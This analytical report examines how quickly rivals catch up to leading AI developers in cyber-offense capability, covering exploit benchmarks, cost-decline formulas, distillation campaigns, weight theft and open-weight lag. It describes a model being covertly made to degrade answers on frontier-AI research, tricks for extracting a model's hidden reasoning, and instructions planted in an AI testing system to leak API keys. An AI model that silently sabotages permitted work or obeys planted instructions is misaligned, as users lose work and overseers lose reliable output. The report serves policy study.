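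Mythos Preview probably kept its lead for longer in exploit development. ExploitBench, one test of this skill, gives a model 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had used 21 of the flaws to run arbitrary code inside V8. No other model did this for any flaw with the benchmark's standard software, though one did it for 2 with a proprietary set-up. By July, SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. So even in the ability that worried Anthropic most, its lead over OpenAI lasted roughly three months.

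OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to the Mythos announcement, because training and testing a model of this size takes far longer than three weeks. OpenAI must have been well on its way to the same capability before Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, so the restriction could not have affected GPT-5.5's development.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful test of whether cyber ability develops as a by-product of training, because Z.ai changed only part of the training. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. Z.ai announced it on August 14, about two months after GLM-5.2. The company says cyber ability developed faster than it expected as it increased post-training, and calls the ability "emergent".

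That word is only partly right, given the deliberate practice on cyber tasks that Axios reported. These are the scores Z.ai itself published for the two models:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards full exploits of 41 browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% |
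| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Build working exploits (869 tasks) | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Build working exploits (869 tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved |

GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 in both coding and hacking, as we would expect if coding skill carries over to hacking. Z.ai reportedly had the model practice finding flaws, yet it improved most at exploiting them. Those gains look like a by-product, though there are other explanations. GLM-5.2 already did well on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3 had less room to improve on that benchmark, and only Z.ai knows how much exploit-writing the practice tasks involved.

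GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent is the average share of 16 steps towards a full exploit that it achieved, pooled over three attempts at each flaw, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. For ExploitGym, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model produces text, which lets a faster model do more in two hours.

CyberGym scores depend heavily on how much the tester tells the model about the bug. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the technology company noze, notes that an older model's success rate rose from 3.45 to 17.12 per cent when it got the most information instead of the least. It adds that Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 was not on the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard on August 18. Three of Z.ai's earlier models were listed there, with GLM-4.7 at 23.5 per cent, GLM-5 at 43.2 and GLM-5.1 at 68.7, so the new claim at least continues a steep and public trend. Anthropic, which has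 no reason to exaggerate a competitor's abilities, also found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June, two months before GLM-5.3 existed, under a license that lets anyone modify them. If Z.ai's account is right, GLM-5.3 was built from those weights. Another group with enough computing power and skill could also have continued training them, without paying for the initial training.

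### Why the leader usually gets there first

Pilz and colleagues describe the economics with a short chain of functions. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* this buys, and the quality of the training methods determines the performance *p* that those operations produce:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which they call the *performance effect*. The access effect can be very large. Training a program to sort images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

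Suppose that capability C costs $1 billion to train and that only the leading developer can spend that much. A smaller developer has $100 million. Once the cost of C falls to $100 million, the smaller developer can also train a model with C. By then, the leader can spend $1 billion to train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, and that model may have a new dangerous capability.

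In practice, leading developers also raise their spending. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Most dangerous abilities seem to need high performance, so the biggest spenders will usually be the first to train a model that has them. But they may not be the first to notice those abilities. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangers may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

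A leader that finds a danger first has time to warn others and prepare defenses, but it has little power over the access effect, which depends on chip prices and on training methods throughout the industry. The leader can keep its own methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues expect secrecy to widen its lead. But employees change jobs, details leak, and other researchers discover the same methods. Governments can use export controls to keep chips from some rivals, but a developer cannot do this by choosing its customers.

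### How long a smaller developer waits

How quickly the access effect works depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose that training a model with ability C costs K today, and that this cost falls by a factor g every year. After t years it is K / g^t. An actor with a budget of K / 10 can afford the training when g^t = 10, which means after

t = ln 10 / ln g years

Researchers disagree widely about g. The table gives the wait for four values of g, for actors with a tenth and a hundredth of the budget.

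| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

The lowest value comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the actor with a tenth of the budget could wait anywhere from 17 to 47 months on this estimate alone. Other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario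 Amodei, and a separate study's estimate of around 3.

The value of 6 represents a middle range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and finds gains that are faster than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing power needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

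The two highest values are the ends of a range from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that achieved the most for their training compute, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year.

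These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers the initial training on text up to 2023. MIRI's analysis covers later models and includes post-training, which Z.ai says produced all of GLM-5.3's gains. That makes the higher figures more relevant to cyber ability in 2026, but they are probably too high, because newer models may have trained on material that resembles the tests, and many reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

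All four values also describe computing power rather than money. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that still holds, a yearly factor of 3 in computing power becomes about 4.2 in cost, and the 25 months fall to 19. The adjustment makes almost no difference at the high end.

A single, steady g is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that progress came in bursts, that one change of architecture accounted for most of the gains, and that very small training runs benefited far less than large ones. The formula is therefore more accurate for a company with a tenth of the leader's budget than for a hobbyist. Epoch AI adds that much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, in which case a small developer without that data would wait longer than the table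 shows.

A rival whose budget matches the leader's does not have to wait at all, since the ratio of budgets is 1 and ln 1 = 0. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2026, which is why it could release GPT-5.5 within weeks. The formula also assumes that each actor trains its own model from scratch, which Z.ai did not have to do for GLM-5.3. A rival that trains on the leader's outputs (distillation) may shorten its wait even further.

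### Cheaper models in better software

A group that cannot train or afford the best model may be able to get better results from a weaker one. It can run the model many times, or put it inside a *harness*, which is software that chooses the model's input, gives it tools and checks its answers.

Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested models and harnesses on a common mistake in web applications, where a site shows a record to anyone who asks for it by number without checking whether the record belongs to them. It scored each model on F1, a measure that is high only if the model finds most of the real flaws and raises few false alarms. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent with little more than a prompt, at about 17 cents per flaw. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code scored between 28 and 37 per cent, depending on the model behind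 it. But the harness made a bigger difference. GPT-5.5 scored 20 per cent without Semgrep's own harness and 61 per cent with it.

Semgrep, which sells that harness, warned that the June results came from one run on one kind of flaw. Its August follow-up, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), gives more reason for caution. GLM-5.2's score was now 26.8 per cent. Mythos found only 20 of 144 known flaws, fewer than most of the other models, including GLM-5.2. That result is weak evidence about the model itself, because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaws at once, and it judged Mythos's answers by a different method. GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2, and Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* says this might be ordinary variation between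 runs. The finding that the harness matters looks more reliable, since in the August tests GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of the known flaws in its best harness as in its worst.

Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once. For example, if a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw in each independent run, it has an 89 per cent chance of finding it at least once in ten runs.

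Anthropic also relies on repeated runs. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Repeated attempts don't help with a task the model can never do, and they produce a lot of output that somebody has to check. According to noze, CyberGym used AI to search for new flaws and got 759 crashes, from which manual review confirmed 9 previously unknown flaws. Exploits are easier to check, because running one shows whether it works. An attacker with a cheap model could therefore let it try all night, provided its chance of success on each attempt is not close to zero.

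In July 2026, Dennison said that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was good at detecting flaws, but that Mythos stood apart because it could turn them into verified exploits at scale. "Nothing open-weight is close to that," he said. People have often missed this distinction between detecting flaws and building working exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a widely cited study by researchers at AISLE tested how well existing models reason about exploits but never asked them to build a working one. The essay adds that the researchers acknowledged this might require abilities at the level of Mythos.

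Dennison's assessment was out of date within weeks. By Z.ai's own count, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2 had. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216, about twice as many as GLM-5.3, so the best closed models were still well ahead. But an attacker with GLM-5.3 can now go beyond detecting vulnerabilities and exploit some of them.

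## What rivals can take from the leading developer

The waiting times in the previous section apply to a rival that does all its own work. In practice, a rival can also train on the answers of the leader's model, steal the model's weights, or learn from what the leader says in public. Stolen weights give the rival the entire model at once. Training on the model's answers transfers only part of its ability, and from an announcement the rival may learn only which problem to work on.

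### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distill their own models, using a large "teacher" model to generate training data for a cheaper "student" model. A rival can do the same with another company's model if it can query that model enough times.

The rival starts by collecting prompts that exercise the skill it wants. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used conversations that people had held with its own MiMo models, and replayed them to Anthropic's Claude. The rival then records the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and tidies the rest. Finally it trains the student to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the words y_1 to y_n, training lowers the quantity

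L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where θ stands for the student's weights, the sum runs over all n words, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word. A word that the student thought 50 per cent likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it thought 90 per cent likely adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights until the teacher's answers are roughly what the student would have written anyway.

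A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to the words it didn't output. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so it learns less from each answer and needs more of them. This is one reason distillation takes large-scale access. Another is that the student needs examples of every kind of task it is supposed to handle.

Rivals particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because it shows how the model reached that answer. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). As a later defense, Anthropic replaced the raw reasoning with a reference code that its own servers could look up. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, saved the codes and got Claude to turn them back into reasoning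 in new sessions.

A rival can also train its own model using grades from the leading developer's model. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which let DeepSeek reward its own model for good attempts. A model trained this way can become better at the task than the model that grades it, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

Anthropic says its experiments show that distillation transfers coding, tool use and general reasoning well, with fewer exchanges than rivals have collected. It also says that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, and it has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous. But the claim fits the evidence that hacking skill grows out of coding skill. If it is right, a filter that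 blocks requests for exploits cannot fully stop rivals from copying the ability to write them, because they can get some of that ability from ordinary programming answers.

Distillation transfers skills poorly when they rarely come up in the prompts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that Z.ai's model did best on traditional benchmarks that a developer might aim for, and worse on tests that are harder to target. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could training towards the benchmarks. The teacher's safeguards don't transfer, and the rival decides which refusals, if any, to train into the student.

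### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says labs there get access through resellers, often called "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. In February it accused three labs of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the counts in its September report are much larger.

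| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
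| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Many of these exchanges did not produce new training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, saving at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and study model designs.

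At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A programmer running several coding agents might also send hundreds a day, so a limit on each account would catch little. The developer has to detect that the accounts are linked. Anthropic says it did this through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronized timing, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another.

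OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to a congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek and others were using "obfuscated" distillation to free-ride on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). In September, three American security agencies backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and says that distillation is the core of their development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

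The advisory gives little evidence for these claims, and its details need checking. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek cannot have used it to train the original R1.

Nearly all of the public evidence comes from the companies whose models' answers were taken and from their government. The accused have said little in reply. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about its model, and a statement quoted by Daily AI Bites (2026) called accusations of stealing American AI "baseless" without addressing any particular campaign. Fortune (2026) noted in February that people disagree about where improper distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. This makes the training method harder to condemn than the use of fake accounts and stolen cards.

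### Was GLM-5.2 distilled?

In June the security-software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Others have cited, among other evidence, that GLM-5.2 tends to identify itself as Claude. This is weak evidence, since a model could learn to do this from Claude transcripts posted on the open web.

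Later disclosures make the suggestion more believable. The agencies' advisory says Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) by mid-2026, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* identifies GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus as the sources. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the campaign Anthropic counted ran in June and July, so much of that material may have come too late for GLM-5.2 and gone into GLM-5.3 instead.

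GLM-5.2's performance doesn't show whether it was distilled from other models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with models older than the ones it was allegedly distilled from. A distilled model that fell short of its teachers could score this way, but so could a model whose developer worked alone and was some months behind.

Z.ai could provide better evidence by letting an independent auditor inspect its training data. The auditor could also run a test without Z.ai's help, because GLM-5.2's weights are public and anyone can use them to calculate the probability the model assigns to a given text. Anthropic and OpenAI would supply answers they sent to the suspect accounts before the model was trained, along with similar answers they sent to ordinary customers. If GLM-5.2 consistently assigned higher probabilities to the first set, that would be strong evidence that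 Z.ai trained on it. A negative result would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because Z.ai may have rewritten the answers before training on them.

Even a positive result would not show how much the answers helped. Measuring that would require training the same base model with and without them, which only Z.ai could do.

### How much a restriction slows distillation

Distilling a model requires querying it, so a rival without access cannot do it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it attributes to the public's lack of access. Only a couple of hundred organizations are approved to use them, so millions of repetitive requests from one of them would be hard to miss. By contrast, when Anthropic publicly released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

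Access control therefore does some of the work of capability control. By choosing its users, a developer also withholds training material from other builders. How much time this buys depends on how much the material was worth. If distillation cuts the cost of reaching an ability by a factor d, and that cost is falling by a factor g each year anyway, then distilling saves the follower

ln d / ln g years

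If distillation halves the cost of building a similar model, the follower can build one about 8 months sooner when costs fall threefold a year, 5 months sooner when they fall sixfold, and 3 months sooner when they fall sixteenfold. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much distillation reduces the cost. Withholding one model removes only part of this head start, because the follower can still learn from other models.

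In the case of GLM-5.3, Anthropic reports that Z.ai's researchers turned public collections of software flaws into practice challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Z.ai eventually gave up on Fable because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then collected solutions from the top model of another leading American developer, which Anthropic does not name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

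Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Z.ai from getting its answers elsewhere. Strict safeguards can close this route only if every developer with a comparable model has them.

Anthropic's account is consistent with Axios's report that GLM-5.3 practiced cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model could have studied worked solutions from an American model and then practiced on its own. Practice matters a great deal for exploits because they are easy to check. A rival without access to the best model can therefore still build one that surpasses the models it can use. Opus 4.6 had almost never managed to exploit Firefox, yet a model it helped to grade came close to Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's tests.

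Rivals can also copy capabilities from the public version of a restricted model, such as Fable 5. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. The cyber filters would have blocked most answers about hacking but not the model's general reasoning, which Anthropic says is enough to transfer some dangerous ability to another model.

Developers can make copying harder without shutting out the public. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful. Starting with Fable 5.1, it also stops new API accounts from editing the text before the reasoning, a common trick for exposing it. Anthropic can also demand identity documents from accounts that look like resellers. The White House said in April that it would share information about foreign distillation attempts with American companies and help them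 coordinate, according to Security Management.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects developers to go further for commercial reasons. A developer cannot easily recover its research costs if it has only six months before somebody distills the result, so he predicts heavier identity checks and more restrictive default access. Honest customers, especially start-ups and foreign firms, would bear much of the burden.

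### Refusing to help rivals build models

A rival can also ask the leader's model for help with its research. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit this. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic said it would make Claude less effective at requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the software for very large training runs. Its stated reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organizations.

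For this kind of request, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user, by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. When Fable 5 detected a request about hacking or biology, by contrast, it openly switched the user to a weaker model.

Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. An engineer with a failing training run could not tell whether the model's advice was wrong by accident or by design. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose thread Willison reposted, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that a company that wants to slow AI's self-improvement should bar itself from using its top model for such research and let everyone else use it, and that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. The frontier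 could still advance, because the leader's staff could continue their research without the model and a rival that caught up could move ahead. But Howard's complaint about power is sound, because the limit slowed everyone except the company that imposed it.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible on June 11, two days after the launch. By Stimson's account, Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the limit. Stimson describes the hidden safeguard as one against distillation, but the system card says the distillation safeguard would be visible to users.

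The argument is likely to return, because in September the three security agencies advised companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the stolen answers less useful. Warning the distillers would defeat the purpose, since they would discard the altered answers. But developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would then be in the same position as Willison's engineer. Blocking requests openly seems the better default, with silent changes kept for accounts that the developer has already tied to a known campaign.

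### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy that can do everything the original can, without having to collect the model's answers and train another model on them. Developers therefore guard weights much more closely than answers, which they have to give users to make money.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the data center. It sorts attackers into five levels and, for each, defines a level of security that would probably stop them.

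| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
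| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and hiring outsiders to attack the defenses. It estimates that no company could reach security level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

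Limiting how fast data can leave the developer's servers is a simple way to protect model weights, and it works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second but in no less than 11 days at a megabyte per second. The limit hardly affects answers to customers, which are short texts. Anthropic included controls of this kind when it raised its security standard in May 2025. That standard was meant to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not states that single out the company for a sophisticated attack. This corresponds to about level 3 on RAND's scale, and the states most interested in a Mythos-class model are at levels 4 and 5.

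Attackers are trying to reach the newest models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, causing it to reveal the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated goal of using an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach the model failed. Anthropic says its own systems were never breached. The case still shows that an attacker can look for a way in through a developer's suppliers. Hosting models abroad gives attackers more targets, and Leicht warns that many countries have not begun to think about securing their data centers.

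In the cases Anthropic describes, Chinese labs took models' answers rather than their weights, perhaps because answers were easier to get. If developers cut off distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, stealing weights will become more attractive, and restricted models will be the most valuable targets.

### What an announcement reveals

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told rivals that a model could write browser exploits at scale. This can change what a rival decides to build. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it worked. A company that thinks the project has a 25 per cent chance of working expects a return of $75 million and doesn't start it. Once a competitor has shown that it can be done, the company might raise its estimate to 80 per cent, expect $240 million and go ahead.

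An announcement also gives rivals a target. In June, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said his company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year, and another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said it had built its own version of Mythos, as Axios reported. Both companies were measuring themselves against Anthropic's models, but that doesn't show that the announcement caused their work, since companies have other reasons to compare themselves with a famous product.

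The announcement must have made little difference to OpenAI, the strongest rival, which had nearly finished GPT-5.5. It probably mattered more to followers that had to choose how to spend a limited budget. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks after Anthropic had shown how far such skills could go. But Z.ai was already improving its models' coding, and would eventually have noticed what else the models could do. The announcement may have brought GLM-5.3's exploit skills forward by some months, but Z.ai would very likely have developed them without it.

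Defenders gained more from the public announcement than attackers and rivals did. Anthropic could have told its launch partners in confidence, but more than 50 organizations would have had to keep the secret while issuing an unusual number of urgent patches. Everyone outside the program, including hospitals, would have had no reason to install those patches quickly, and attackers and rivals might still have found out before they did.

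How much detail to publish is a separate choice. Defenders need to know what the model can do, which software is affected and how soon others may catch up, but they don't need the training methods or working exploits for unpatched flaws. Anthropic described how its researchers search for flaws, but their setup is so simple that it would probably be the first thing a competent rival tried.

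## How long a lead lasts and how it is measured

The time a developer gains by restricting a dangerous model depends on the *lag*, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in one group of models and its appearance in another. The length of the lag depends on whether the second group is other companies' closed models, models that anyone can download, or models that run on consumer hardware.

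### Who catches up

Another closed developer can catch up quickly, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-5.5 about three weeks after the Mythos announcement. Most attackers gain little from this, because the second company also refuses requests and bans accounts. But the capability then stays restricted only if both companies keep restricting it.

The lag to the first open-weight model matters most for misuse, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It is also the lag researchers usually measure. Someone who downloads a model still needs hardware that can run it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 chips, which Nvidia makes for data centers.

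People who don't own such chips can rent them cheaply. AISI estimates that one attempt at its network simulation, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. AISI also compared pairs of models on single tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' list prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. The per-task prices also leave out any task that the cheaper model sometimes fails.

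A model for a home computer has to be small as well as open-weight, so it usually arrives later than larger open-weight models. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 study which found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. The study is more than a year old and covers general ability rather than hacking. An attacker who can rent a server may not need to wait for a smaller model, but the cloud company can notice the attack and close the account, which nobody can do to a home computer.

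### Subtracting release dates

To measure the open-weight lag, researchers give an open-weight model a test, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and subtract the release dates. If an open-weight model O has score s(O) and release date r(O), the lag is

L = r(O) − min { r(C) : s(C) ≥ s(O) }

where C can be any closed model. Suppose closed models scored 30 per cent in January, 42 per cent in April and 55 per cent in July, and an open model scores 40 per cent in September. The April model was the first to reach 40 per cent, so the lag is five months.

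Real models' scores rarely match this neatly, and the choice of rule can change the answer by months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. On the version that Epoch AI used in May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 20, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scored 153.5. If no other closed model passed 151.6 between those two, the formula counts from Gemini 3 Pro and gives five months. Counting instead from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 has overtaken, gives more than eight months.

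The scores are also uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples. Under this lenient rule, the average lag between January 1 and May 28, 2026 was four months. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

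Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of the period, whereas AISI and CAISI compare release dates. The first method gives a longer lag because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If open models come out every three months and each is four months behind at release, the lag is almost seven months just before the next one appears, and five and a half on average.

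With either method, researchers start from an open model and look back. But a defender who has just heard about a new closed model wants to know how long it will be until people can download something similar, and nobody can measure that until it has happened.

### What the studies found

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, covering skills such as finding flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). The easiest 18 require a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 are meant for people with ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

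The open models were further behind on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's charts show OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in first place, ahead of Mythos 5.

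The measured length of a lead can depend on whether we count a single success or require reliability. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. In a preliminary joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The first model to do that was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before Kimi K3 came out. Measured by first completion, the lag was therefore a little over three months. Kimi K3 had not caught up in reliability, since the two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

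On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code with any of the flaws, while the best models did so with an average of 20. The best models still held their lead in that ability in July.

CAISI combines several benchmarks on a scale that works like chess ratings. A model that is D points ahead of another has 10^(D/400) times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of solving it, or 91 per cent. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and six months overall. CAISI's separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found it about eight months behind overall, a gap that goes back to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Hong reported for the Korean outlet Digital Today that CAISI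 used nine benchmarks in five areas.

Epoch AI also has a cyber version of its index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 16, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on this index, matches the score that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

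| Study | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | At least 7 months |
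| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, from 2023 | Overall index | 3 months |
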